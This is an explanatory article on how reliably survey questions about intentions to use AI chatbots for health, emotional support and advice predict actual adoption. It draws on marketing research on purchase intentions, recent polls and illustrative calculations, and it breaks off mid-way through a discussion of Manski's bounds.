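# How well stated-intention surveys forecast the adoption of AI for health, companionship and advice

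## What do these surveys ask, and what would count as a good forecast?

In a stated-intention survey, people report what they will do, would do or plan to do. Market researchers have long used these surveys to estimate sales of new products. In *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, Morwitz reviewed about 60 years of this research and concluded that purchase intentions predict sales, though imperfectly. Pollsters now ask whether people want, would consider or plan to use AI for medical questions, emotional support, companionship or personal advice. Forecasters and lawmakers treat the answers as evidence of future use.

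Most of these questions concern chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. In June 2026, 51% of US adults said they used one, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's August report on chatbots and health found that 34% used them for at least one of eight health reasons.

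The intention share is the percentage of respondents who say they will or would adopt a particular use of AI. The conversion rate is the fraction of people giving a certain answer who later adopt that use. The intention-behaviour gap is the difference between what people said they would do and what they did. Pollsters expect such a gap. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) wrote that surveys measure beliefs and attitudes well but struggle to predict who will vote. He attributed this mainly to respondents forecasting their own actions poorly and often describing what they hope to do.

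### Five kinds of question

Polls on AI use measure five different things: whether people are comfortable with a particular use of AI, want to use AI that way, would do so under some condition, plan to do so by some date, or have already done so. News reports often don't distinguish between them.

Questions about comfort measure how people feel about a use of AI. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in April 2026 were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. This is not a forecast that 63% will avoid doing so, because people can be nervous about AI and still expect to use it. In an Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of American adults agreed that products using AI made them nervous, and 63% expected to use AI tools more in future. If the same people answered both questions, at least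 26% of them held both views.

Pollsters rarely ask people directly whether they want to use AI. The closest they come is asking non-users why they don't use it. Among US adults who do not use chatbots, 60% cite lack of interest rather than lack of access or skill, as The Next Web (2026) reported from Pew's February survey. That is about 31% of all adults. Wanting to use AI doesn't specify when someone will use it, and someone with no interest in a medical chatbot today may become interested after receiving a worrying test result.

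Other questions set a condition. In 2022 Pew asked Americans whether they would want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. Respondents who have never sought such support have to imagine both the need and the product, so their answers may be affected by hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined choice and what they do when the choice is real and has consequences. A forecast for the whole population also has to account for how many people seek help. If 20% of people would use a chatbot when seeking help, and 10% seek help in a given year, only 2% of the population will use one that year, assuming that people who seek help are as willing as everyone else and that they all do as they said.

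A plan comes closest to a forecast because it names an act and a date by which it should have happened. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 respondents, weighted to match registered voters, which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates running that year. Fifteen percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot. The firm's write-up, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, describes these people as planning to use one, which is stronger than "somewhat likely".

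Some survey questions measure use rather than intention. In Pew's June survey, half of chatbot users, or about a quarter of all adults, said they used chatbots to figure out what was causing symptoms. This is self-reported use, which depends on memory and candour. It can differ from recorded use, which is taken from chat logs, browsing histories or company data and depends on neither.

### When one question mixes two of them

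Pollsters sometimes ask about past and planned use in a single question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 24–28 September 2026. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Labow introduces these figures by saying that few adults "are using" AI as a source of election information, which treats people who only plan to use it as users.

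The 21% combines adults who had already used AI in this way with those who planned to, which makes it hard to check as a forecast after the election. Suppose that 15% of adults turned out to have used AI in this way, and that nobody did so without having planned to. If 8% had already done it at the time of the AP-NORC poll, then 13% were planners and 7% followed through, a conversion rate of 54%. If 14% had already done it, then 7% were planners and only 1% followed through, a conversion rate of 14%. The same poll result and outcome could therefore mean that planners were fairly reliable or that most of them did not do what they planned.

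A question about use alone gave a much lower figure. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people on 12–18 October. The 13-point gap between this figure and AP-NORC's 21% is only a rough estimate of the share who were planning to use AI, because the two polls differ in other ways. Pew asked about chatbots, while AP-NORC asked about AI, which some respondents may take to include the AI summaries at the top of search results.

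### What makes a use sensitive

A domain is sensitive when people have reasons to keep their behaviour in it private, or when a mistake in it could seriously harm them. Health, companionship and personal advice tend to be sensitive for several such reasons.

Stigma, the disapproval that attaches to people who do a certain thing, is likely to cause social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Pew's June survey gives some idea of public attitudes. In it, 39% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for support with loneliness, while 19% thought they helped more. The split was 36% to 17% for depression and 29% to 22% for stress. Someone who tells a surveyor that they talk to a chatbot out of loneliness is admitting both that they are lonely and that they use a remedy many people think is harmful.

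Among people who already used chatbots for health, only 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal information about their health with one, while 42% would be somewhat comfortable and 25% not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Their privacy concerns had not stopped them from using chatbots, but may have limited what they typed.

Fear of judgement can increase chatbot use, even where stigma reduces it. Thirty-five percent of chatbot users, or about 18% of all adults, said they used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. People who are too embarrassed to ask a doctor or a friend may ask a chatbot instead, then be reluctant to tell an interviewer about it. Sensitivity may therefore raise use while lowering the reported figure, so a forecaster cannot assume that unease in a poll means low adoption.

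People also use chatbots for high-stakes decisions. Among chatbot users, 29% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider, and bad advice on that decision can delay treatment. High stakes might make people more cautious in practice than they expected to be, or lead them to consult every source they can once they have a real problem. It is hard to tell which will happen from an answer they gave while healthy.

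### What counts as adoption

A forecast of adoption needs to define how much use counts as adoption. Surveys count people who have ever used a product, used it in the past year, use it monthly or use it daily, and these measures give different numbers for the same population at the same time.

The accuracy of an adoption forecast depends on how much use counts as adoption. In November 2025 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 US adults how often they used AI for personal activities. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21% used it daily, 16% weekly and 26% occasionally, while 38% never did. A forecast made in April that 40% of adults would be using AI in their personal lives by November would have been 22 points too low if any use counted, nearly exact if only weekly or daily use counted, and almost double the true figure if only daily use counted.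 The threshold also affects how fast adoption appears to grow. Between April and November the daily share rose by half, from 14% to 21%, while the share using AI at all rose by about a quarter, from 49% to 62%.

Small changes in wording can change what a question measures. In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% of adults had. In the questionnaire for *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew changed the wording to "Do you ever use", and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped belongs in the earlier count but probably not in the later one, so the 16-point rise may understate the growth in current use. Pew asks about frequency separately, with options from "almost constantly" to "less often".

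Readers need to be equally careful about which group a percentage describes. The 50% who ask chatbots about symptoms are half of chatbot users, so a headline that omits "of chatbot users" makes the practice seem twice as common as it is.

A forecast that can be checked later would specify a population, a behavior, a frequency and a date, for example "by December 2027, 15% of US adults will use a chatbot for emotional support at least once a month". It would also specify how use will be measured, whether by self-report or from usage records.

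### Right about the total, wrong about the people

Even with all of that fixed, a poll can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Aggregate accuracy means that the predicted share of adopters is close to the actual share. Individual accuracy means that the particular people who said yes are the ones who adopt. Take 1,000 invented respondents, of whom 200 say they will use a chatbot for medical advice within a year and 800 say they will not:

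| Answer | Later adopted | Did not adopt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Said no | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 people polled, 20% said they would adopt and 18% did. But 180 people did something other than what they said, since 100 who said yes did not adopt and 80 who said no did. The individual error counts all 180, while the aggregate error is only the difference between the two groups, which is 20 people, or two points. Most observers would call the poll a success because that gap is smaller than the sampling error one would expect with 1,000 people.

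The answers in this example are 82% correct, but predicting "no" for everybody would have been equally accurate, because 820 people did not adopt. The poll is still informative, because people who said yes were five times as likely to adopt as people who said no (50% versus 10%).

This kind of cancellation is partly luck. If the two conversion rates stay the same but only 5% of respondents say yes, adoption is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10%, or 12%, more than double the intention share. If 60% say yes, adoption is 34%, just over half the intention share. The same conversion rates can therefore make one poll look far too low and another far too high. When few people say yes, as is often the case for sensitive uses of AI, the people who said no have a large effect on adoption because there are so many of them.

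Calibration is the adjustment of stated intentions with past conversion rates, so that forecasts match observed adoption on average. If a forecaster knew from an earlier, similar case that 50% of people who intended to adopt did so, along with 10% of those who did not intend to, a new intention share of 20% would become a forecast of 18%, and one of 5% would become 12%. Calibration corrects the total but does not identify which of the 800 people who did not intend to adopt will change their minds. The total is usually what matters to a regulator estimating how many people a rule would affect. A clinic that wants to know which of its patients will ask a chatbot before they ring has to predict what individuals will do, which is harder.

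### Who answers

All of this assumes that the respondents resemble the population and answer sincerely. A probability sample is drawn at random from the population. Most American pollsters who use this method online, including AP-NORC and Pew, maintain a panel that they recruit by drawing residential addresses or telephone numbers at random. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, often through advertisements or websites that offer rewards for completing surveys.

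In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the results with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records (*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*). The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples overstated current vaping, for example. Although their members were recruited randomly, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, which Pew attributes to an excess of civically engaged people on such panels.

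For rare behaviour, the greater danger is respondents who answer yes to anything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, planted impossible items in an opt-in survey of 11,114 people. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist. Before any screening, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. That share fell to 1% after Mercer removed everyone who had fallen for a trap question. So if 6% of adults in an unscreened opt-in poll report having an AI companion, it is hard to tell whether any of them do.

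## How well do stated intentions predict behaviour in general?

Sincere respondents in a well-drawn sample can still be wrong about what they will do. Researchers measure this error by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. In 1988, Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw combined the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis. Across 87 behaviours, the average correlation between intention and behaviour was .53, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

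Intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour, which is the square of that correlation. In a group where half the people intend to do something and half end up doing it, a correlation of .53 means that 76.5% of those who intended to act would do so, along with 23.5% of those who did not. Predictions based on intentions would be wrong for almost one person in four, compared with about one in two for guessing.

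Intentions can correlate strongly with behaviour and still give the wrong total. Suppose people who put their chance of using a product at 50%, 70% and 90% go on to use it at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Stated chances and actual rates correlate perfectly across the three groups, yet every stated chance is 40 points too high. Surveying more people would not fix this, because all three groups overestimate their use. Sun and Morwitz (2010) note in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* that intentions data often contain systematic biases like this one. Intentions also change after the survey.

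A correlation also does not show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who has gone running every week for years will probably both intend to run next week and do it, and habit could explain both. Experiments can test whether intentions cause behaviour by raising some participants' intentions, for example with a persuasive message, and comparing their later behaviour with a control group's. Webb and Sheeran pooled experiments of this kind in 2006 and found that behaviour changed too, but by less than intentions did. A campaign that makes many more people willing to consult a medical chatbot may therefore produce a much smaller rise in use.

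### Broken plans and unplanned purchases

People fail to carry out their plans for ordinary reasons. Morwitz gives the example of someone who intends to replace a car within six months but then loses their job or has to pay for a major home repair. The manufacturer might also delay the new model, or interest rates might rise. Other people buy a car they hadn't planned to buy because theirs breaks down.

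Citing the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, Morwitz writes that it is less common for people to buy without having intended to than to intend to buy and fail. This makes sense, since a person who doesn't intend to buy a car can stick to that answer by doing nothing. Even so, in many studies most purchases come from people who had reported no plan to buy, according to Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*. That is again because there are so many of them. An invented group of 100 households shows how the wording of the question affects this:

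| Before the period | Households | Later bought a car |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to buy | 10 | 6 |
| Might buy | 30 | 6 |
| Do not expect to buy | 60 | 3 |

If the survey asks 100 households "Do you plan to buy a car?", 10 say yes, and 60% of those buy one. Only 10% of the 90 that say no buy a car, but they make nine of the 15 purchases.

If the survey asks "Might you buy a car?" instead, 40 households say yes and 30% of them buy, while 5% of the other 60 do. The conversion rate has fallen in both groups, although no household has behaved differently. The looser question moved the undecided households from the "no" group to the "yes" group. They were less likely to buy than the households with a plan but more likely than the rest, so moving them lowered both rates. For the same reason, a forecaster who knows what share of people carry out a plan to use AI can't apply that rate to people who "would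 consider" using it.

One solution is to ask people how likely they are to buy something. The economist Thomas Juster developed an 11-point scale for this, with a verbal description for each point. Fewer people choose zero on this scale than say no when asked whether they intend to buy, because they can allow for unplanned events. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1991 review that found the Juster scale substantially better at predicting purchases than other intention scales. They also suggest that it may suit cheap, casual purchases, since few people plan to buy a candy bar next month but many realise that they probably will. Similarly, a healthy person has no plan to ask a chatbot about a rash, but may know that they would if they got one.

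Some of the gap between what people value and what they do appears before they buy anything. In *Seeking Socially Responsible Consumers* (2026), participants rated how important thirteen aspects of a recent purchase had been to them, and reported which they had considered and which they had searched for. They were much less likely to have searched for aspects not closely related to the product's quality and price, even when they had considered them, and the correlation weakened at each stage. The study asked about past purchases, so it did not test forecasting, but it suggests that answers about comfort or general approval deserve less weight than stated plans.

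### When intentions predict better

Intentions predict some purchases better than others, and in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) tried to identify why. Researchers have examined whether the product is new, whether it is durable, how far into the future the survey question extends and how specific the question is.

Stated intentions appear to predict behaviour less well for new products. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) compared "really new" products with "incrementally new" ones, which are closer to what consumers already know. People followed through less often on intentions to buy the really new products, and the difference grew over time. Those who intended to buy an incrementally new product were also more likely to have decided when, where and how to act, which is called an implementation intention.

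Getting medical advice from a chatbot is really new for someone who has never used one, but someone who uses ChatGPT every day for work would only be adding another topic. If Alexander's result applies to chatbots, current users who say they will ask one about their health should follow through more often than non-users who give the same answer. Conversion rates from 2022, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot, would then probably be too low for 2026, when about half of US adults use one.

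*On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* (Kalwani and Silk, 1982) re-analysed several sets of data and found that purchases of durable goods rose in a straight line with stated intention. For branded packaged goods, such as groceries, a line that bends at a threshold fitted better. On a straight line, each step up the intention scale adds the same amount to the expected purchase rate, but where there is a threshold, a step on one side of it can add much more than a step on the other, so average intention could rise without much effect on sales. Chatbots are more like groceries than durable goods, because they are cheap or free to try and people use them repeatedly. If so, a public shift from "definitely not" to "probably not" may lead to little extra adoption.

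In earlier work, Armstrong listed six conditions under which intentions are useful for prediction:

- the event is important to the respondent
- the respondent has a plan, or at least those with strong intentions do
- the respondent is able to carry out the plan
- new information is unlikely to change the plan before the forecast date
- the person answering is the one who decides
- the respondent reports the plan correctly

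Buying a car within a year meets most of these conditions. Asking a chatbot about a symptom easily meets the third, since anyone with a phone can do it, and usually meets the fifth. It tends to fail the second, because people can't plan when they will have symptoms. It may also fail the fourth, because AI companies release new models every few months and a single news story about dangerous advice could put people off. Whether respondents report correctly depends partly on how embarrassing they find the subject.

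### Do intentions add anything to past sales?

An intentions survey is useful only if it predicts behaviour better than past behaviour does. If 20% of households bought a car last year, a forecaster can predict 20% for next year without asking anyone. A correlation between intentions and behaviour does not prove that a survey would improve on that forecast.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with three data sets on car purchases and one on wireless telephone subscriptions. In each case, researchers had asked people about their intentions and later asked the same people, or the same panel, what they had bought. The French car survey had between 2,190 and 2,890 respondents a year, and the larger of the two American car surveys had more than 124,000 in each period. The wireless survey had 100 respondents for each forecast.

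The team used four methods to adjust the raw intentions for errors seen in an earlier period, then averaged the four resulting forecasts. They compared this combined forecast with one that assumed purchases would stay the same. The table gives the average error of the combined forecast divided by that of the no-change forecast, so a figure below 1 means the survey helped.

| Data | Months ahead | Number of forecasts | Relative error |
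|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1961–65 | 12 | 4 | .67 |
| French cars, 1978–87 | 14 | 10 | .74 |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 6 | 3 | .57 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 2 | 24 | .66 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 3 | 12 | .64 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 6 | 8 | .59 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 12 | 4 | .74 |

The survey reduced the error in every case, by about a third on average. Wireless subscriptions were growing, so the team also tried a forecast that continued half of the past trend. This was barely more accurate than assuming no change, with a relative error of .96 or .97.

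The gains were small in absolute terms where sales were stable. About 20% of the French sample bought a car in a given year, and the no-change forecast missed by only 0.66 of a percentage point on average, so cutting that error by a quarter makes the forecast less than 0.2 of a point more accurate. Surveys can improve forecasts more when behaviour is changing quickly, as AI use is, although people's intentions may be changing quickly too.

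As Armstrong and colleagues expected, the wireless survey's questions about the next three or six months were more useful than those about the next year. But the survey helped most at six months, more than at two, possibly because little changes in two months, so a no-change forecast is hard to beat. Intentions could be most accurate over a short period and still be most useful over a somewhat longer one.

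The only earlier study had reached the opposite conclusion. In 1997 Lee, Elango and Schnaars compared forecasts based on past sales with forecasts based on buying plans for cars and houses, using plans collected by the Conference Board, an American business research group. They found the plans of very little use. Armstrong and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by swapping methods. When they applied their own method to the Conference Board data, as far as those data allowed, past sales still gave better forecasts than intentions. Intentions still did better in their own data, even with the 1997 method. The disagreement therefore seemed to come from differences in the data.

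Armstrong and colleagues suggested several explanations for the conflict between the two studies. The Conference Board's survey offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers. It covered about 3,000 households a month, a small sample given how few households buy a car or a house in any six months. It also did not check what its respondents later bought, so Lee, Elango and Schnaars had to take sales figures from industry and government publications. With only two studies to compare, Armstrong and colleagues called for more research.

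Polls on AI mostly resemble the Conference Board's survey. They offer a few verbal answers to one or two thousand people, and pollsters seldom ask the same respondents later what they did. The favourable results came from researchers who had followed up their respondents and had already seen how an earlier round of intentions turned out. They had also deliberately chosen products for which they expected intentions to predict behaviour. Their methods need past data on the behaviour, so they declined to generalise to new products. A first poll on a new use of AI has no earlier round to correct it, so the one-third reduction in error is closer to a best case than to what such a poll is likely to achieve.

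### How asking changes behaviour

Asking people about their intentions may change what they do, which complicates studies that follow up the same respondents. Market researchers call this the mere-measurement effect. Earlier research had shown that asking people whether they intended to buy a type of product affected how many bought it. *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) extended this finding to the choice of brand. Car owners asked whether they intended to buy a car were more likely to buy the brand they already owned.

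A likely explanation is that the question reminds people of their existing attitudes, which they then act on. If most people like the product, asking about it raises sales. Asking repeatedly may strengthen people's existing leanings, so that enthusiasts buy more and doubters buy less. Opinion on AI companionship is divided, so a survey could have little effect on respondents' total use but still make their answers look more predictive than they would if the survey hadn't influenced them.

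People who are asked about their intentions become more likely to act on them, an effect Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz called self-generated validity. A study that follows only its own respondents will therefore find a stronger link between intention and behaviour than exists in the rest of the population. To detect the effect, researchers have to compare people who answered an intentions question with similar people who didn't.

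The effect on a forecast can be modest. Suppose that 20% of people intend to use a medical chatbot, and that 50% of them do so if they are surveyed but only 40% if they aren't. If 10% of everyone else uses one either way, a forecast based on the behaviour of survey respondents would be 18%, while the true figure for the population would be 16%. A national poll of 1,000 people can't noticeably change behaviour in a country of millions, so the whole two-point difference is forecasting error.

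Armstrong and colleagues checked whether the effect explained their wireless results by comparing their forecasts with subscription data from a separate sample of households and from a firm that tracked the market. The forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate than those based on past sales. Asking the question may have strengthened the link between intentions and purchases, but it did not fully explain it.

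### What studies of AI have measured

Many academic studies examine why people intend to use AI, often using one of a few related theories. The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, explains intentions by a person's attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they feel they have. The technology acceptance model, from the late 1980s, adapts this approach to computers and focuses on whether people think a system is useful and easy to use. A later version, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, adds factors such as social influence and support from the user's organisation, and an extension adds price, enjoyment and habit.

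All of these theories treat intention as the step just before action, so a study that explains intention can appear to have explained use. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled 27 studies with a combined sample of 33,833. Students with a favourable attitude to generative AI were much more likely to intend to use it (a correlation of .58), and those who expected it to improve their performance were also more likely to (.39). Perceived cost had a weak negative correlation with intention (−.17). The results for every factor varied widely between studies.

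All of these correlations have intention as the outcome. The .58 for students is slightly higher than the .53 that Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw found, but theirs relates intention to behaviour, while the student figure relates one opinion about AI to another. If favourable attitudes go with intentions, and only some intentions lead to use, then attitudes will usually predict use less well than they predict intentions.

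Other studies do measure use, but in the same questionnaire as intention. If 400 of 1,000 students already use ChatGPT and say they intend to use it, and the other 600 neither use it nor intend to, the correlation between intention and use is a perfect 1. This shows only that current users expect to continue. A forecaster needs to know how many of the 600 will start and how many of the 400 will stop, but the correlation would be 1 whatever those numbers turned out to be.

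When a survey asks about intention and use on the same day, it is also unclear which influences the other. One study in Diao and colleagues' meta-analysis, a survey of 405 people in Hong Kong, found a correlation of .34 between how often people used generative AI and whether they intended to use it. The meta-analysis lists frequency of use as a possible influence on intention, but the same correlation could be cited as evidence that intention drives use. Asking both questions at once may also inflate the correlation, since people who have just said they use something often may want their next answer to be consistent.

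Studies that follow the same people avoid some of these problems. In 2025 the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, for eight weeks. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed them before they had training or access and again in the final week. They matched 133 people across the two surveys and dropped nine who gave the same answer to every item, leaving 124.

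On average, the employees found Copilot less useful than they had expected. Their intention to use it changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. A poll that reported only the average would have made intentions look stable.

Individual employees' answers changed much more. The researchers had sorted employees into three groups by their initial views of Copilot's usefulness and ease of use, their trust in it and their intention to use it. After eight weeks, 40% of the Skeptics had moved up to the Cautiously Positive group, and 68% of the Champions had moved down to a less enthusiastic group. These movements largely offset each other, so the size of each group changed only modestly. Some of the movement was probably noise, because people who give unusually high or low answers in one survey tend to give more ordinary ones in the next, even if nothing has happened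 in between. The study had no comparison group without Copilot to show how much of the change this explains.

As people gained experience with Copilot, their use of it for communication and summarising held up fairly well, while their use of it for data, charts and presentations declined. A single question about whether someone intends to "use AI" would not capture this difference. The same could be true of health, where a person might try a chatbot for several purposes but keep using it only to make sense of test results.

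Even this study doesn't show how well intentions predict adoption. The employer supplied Copilot and required training before granting access, so staff did not have to find, choose or pay for it. Both surveys measured intention, and the second asked people who had just spent eight weeks with Copilot. To test a forecast, researchers would need to record the intentions of people who don't yet use AI, let them decide for themselves whether to start, and check months later who had.

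The US Census Bureau's business survey allows a rougher check. The Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months, so analysts can compare the expected share with the share that reports using AI six months later. As in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, the expected share has to do better than a simple alternative. That alternative should be a continuation of the recent trend, because almost any forecast of growth will beat an assumption of no change while AI use is rising. The question about use also has to stay the same. If the Bureau first asks about AI used to produce goods or services and later about AI used for any business purpose, the share will rise even if no firm has done anything new, and firms will seem to have underestimated their adoption. Accurate expectations from firms would also be weak evidence about individuals, because firms can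 budget for software months ahead, but few people know that far ahead when they will feel ill or lonely.

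## How is an intention share turned into a forecast?

The simplest forecasts use people's answers without adjustment. Armstrong and colleagues describe two common methods. One predicts that the share of buyers will equal the share of respondents who gave a positive answer. The other converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and uses the average as the predicted share. Both methods' forecasts are often consistently too high or consistently too low, so forecasters usually adjust the answers first.

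To illustrate the main adjustments, suppose pollsters ask 1,000 adults how likely they are to use a chatbot for emotional support in the next 12 months. They offer the five answers that Morwitz gives as typical of market research, from "definitely will" to "definitely will not". Fifty people say they definitely will and 150 say they probably will, so the intention share is 20%.

### Weighting each answer

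A conversion weight is the conversion rate that a forecaster assigns to one answer. To get the forecast, the forecaster multiplies the share of people who gave each answer by that answer's weight, then adds up the results. The weights below are invented, but they fall as the stated intention weakens, as one would expect.

| Answer | Respondents | Conversion weight | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
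| Definitely will | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Probably will | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| Might or might not | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Probably will not | 250 | 6% | 15 |
| Definitely will not | 350 | 2% | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 127 |

The forecast is 12.7%. A "top-box" rule is a cruder version of the same method that gives the most positive answer a weight of 100% and every other answer a weight of 0%. Here it gives 5%. Counting the top two answers gives 20%. A top-box rule can still come close to the right total if the number of enthusiasts who don't adopt happens to match the number of doubters who do, but the method doesn't ensure this.

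The best weights come from an earlier survey on the same product and a second survey of the same people to see who bought it. A new product has no such history, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest borrowing rates from similar products or using established industry norms. Jamieson and Bass (1989) describe several sets of these norms compiled by market researchers. Sun and Morwitz recommend a small pilot study, in which researchers ask about intentions and then wait to see what people do. A pilot gives better weights but delays the forecast by as long as the period being forecast.

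An error in the weight for an answer affects the forecast more when more people give that answer. If the true rate for "definitely will" is 50% rather than 60%, adoption will be half a point lower than forecast. If the true rate for the two negative answers is 10 points higher than assumed, adoption will be six points higher than forecast, because 600 of the 1,000 respondents gave those answers. Yet analysts tend to argue about how far to discount the enthusiasts' answers.

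Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, wrote the two-answer version as x = pr + (1 − p)s. Here x is the share of the population that buys, p is the share that intends to buy, r is the share of intenders who buy, and s is the share of everyone else who buys. He observed that people without a stated intention accounted for most purchases and for most of the year-to-year change in purchases. How well a survey forecasts therefore depends largely on whether p rises and falls with s.

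Suppose the share of people who say they will adopt (p) rises from 5% to 6%, the adoption rate among those who say they won't (s) rises from 10% to 14%, and the rate among those who say they will (r) stays at 50%. A forecaster who keeps the old weights predicts that adoption will rise from 12.0% to 12.4%, but it actually rises to 16.2%. The forecast gets the direction right but misses most of the growth, which came mostly from people who had said no.

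Giving each answer level its own weight does not always improve the forecast. When Armstrong and colleagues did this for the ten levels in the French car survey, the error was 92% of the error from assuming no change in sales. With two weights, one for people who intended to buy and one for everyone else, it was 79%. In the wireless data, separate weights for each answer did slightly better than two. Separate weights use more of the detail in people's answers, but each is based on fewer people and so is less reliable.

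### Asking for a chance instead of a plan

A pollster can ask respondents for a numerical probability instead of guessing what "probably" means. Juster designed an 11-point scale for this and tested it directly against ordinary intentions questions.

In July 1964 the US Census Bureau asked households about their buying intentions in its regular quarterly survey. A few days later, interviewers returned to a random sample of them and asked about the "prospects" that someone in the family would buy a car within six, 12 and 24 months. Respondents chose a number from a card that ran from 10, "Certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", through 5, "Fairly good possibility (5 in 10)", to 0, "No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)". The interviewers came back in January 1965 to find out who had bought a car.

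Answers on the scale explained about 17% of the variation in car purchases between households, while the ordinary intentions questions explained about 9%. Once Juster accounted for the scale, the intentions questions explained nothing more. Neither figure could have come near 100%, because even a perfectly accurate 30% chance of buying a car leaves it uncertain whether a particular household will buy one.

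Much of the improvement came from the 300 households that had answered "no" to the ordinary question about whether they intended to buy. They bought 32 cars. The 180 households that chose zero for all three periods bought eight of these, a rate of about 4%, while the 120 that gave at least one answer above zero bought 24, a rate of 20%.

The wording seems to matter more than the number of points. An earlier experiment asked 97 households about their plans, also on a scale from 0 to 10, with zero labelled "no plans at all". The scale performed no better than an ordinary intentions question. Juster attributed this to the wording, since someone with no plan but a fair chance of buying would presumably choose zero. In a Detroit pilot, only point 5 had odds beside it ("50-50"), and answers bunched there. The bunching disappeared when Juster put odds beside every point. *The role of stated intentions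 in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) also concluded that questions about probability yield more useful information than yes/no questions.

The forecast from the scale is the average of the answers. Suppose the 1,000 people in the invented poll had used the scale, and 450 chose zero, 350 chose 1 to 4 with an average of 2, and 200 chose 5 or more with an average of 7. If zero counts as a 1% chance, the forecast is 0.45 × 1% + 0.35 × 20% + 0.20 × 70%, or about 21%.

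The average stated chance can still be wrong. In the 1964 test, respondents' average chance of buying a car within six months was 12%, but 17% of households bought one. A strike had made new cars scarce that autumn, so the gap would probably have been larger without it. Juster concluded that people tend to buy sooner than they expect. Respondents' answers about the next 12 months predicted purchases over the next six months better than their answers about six months did.

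A forecaster could correct for such a shortfall, but one past case isn't enough to tell whether to add the missing five points or scale the share up in proportion. For the invented poll's 21%, adding gives 26% and scaling gives about 30%.

When a behaviour is rare, the forecast can also depend on what probability is assigned to people who choose zero. If 90% of people choose zero for AI companionship, counting them as having no chance of using it adds nothing to the forecast. Counting them at 2.5%, the midpoint between 0 and 5%, adds more than two percentage points, which could be most of the total. Juster had the same problem with household appliances and thought the true probability for people who chose zero was probably close to 0%.

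The chances people give on related questions may not add up. A family that is 80% likely to buy one of four appliances, and equally likely to choose any of them, should give each a 20% chance, but Juster suspected that some would answer 80% for all four. People who expect to ask a chatbot about symptoms, stress or a relationship, but don't know which, could make the same mistake, so a pollster shouldn't add up their answers to estimate how many will use AI for at least one personal problem.

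### What a yes/no answer can tell a forecaster

Most published polls do not ask respondents how likely they are to act, so a forecaster often has only the share who said yes. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much a forecaster can learn from that share in the best case. He assumed that respondents know their chances of acting and say yes only if the chance is at least 50%. He also assumed that these chances are correct, so that 30% of people with a 30% chance go on to act.

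Under these assumptions, everyone who says yes has between a 50% and 100% chance of adopting, and everyone who says no has between a 0% and 50% chance. If s is the intention share (not Juster's s), adoption is lowest, at 0.5s, when everyone who says yes has a 50% chance and everyone who says no has a 0% chance. It is highest, at s + 0.5(1 − s), or 0.5 + 0.5s, when those chances are 100% and 50%.

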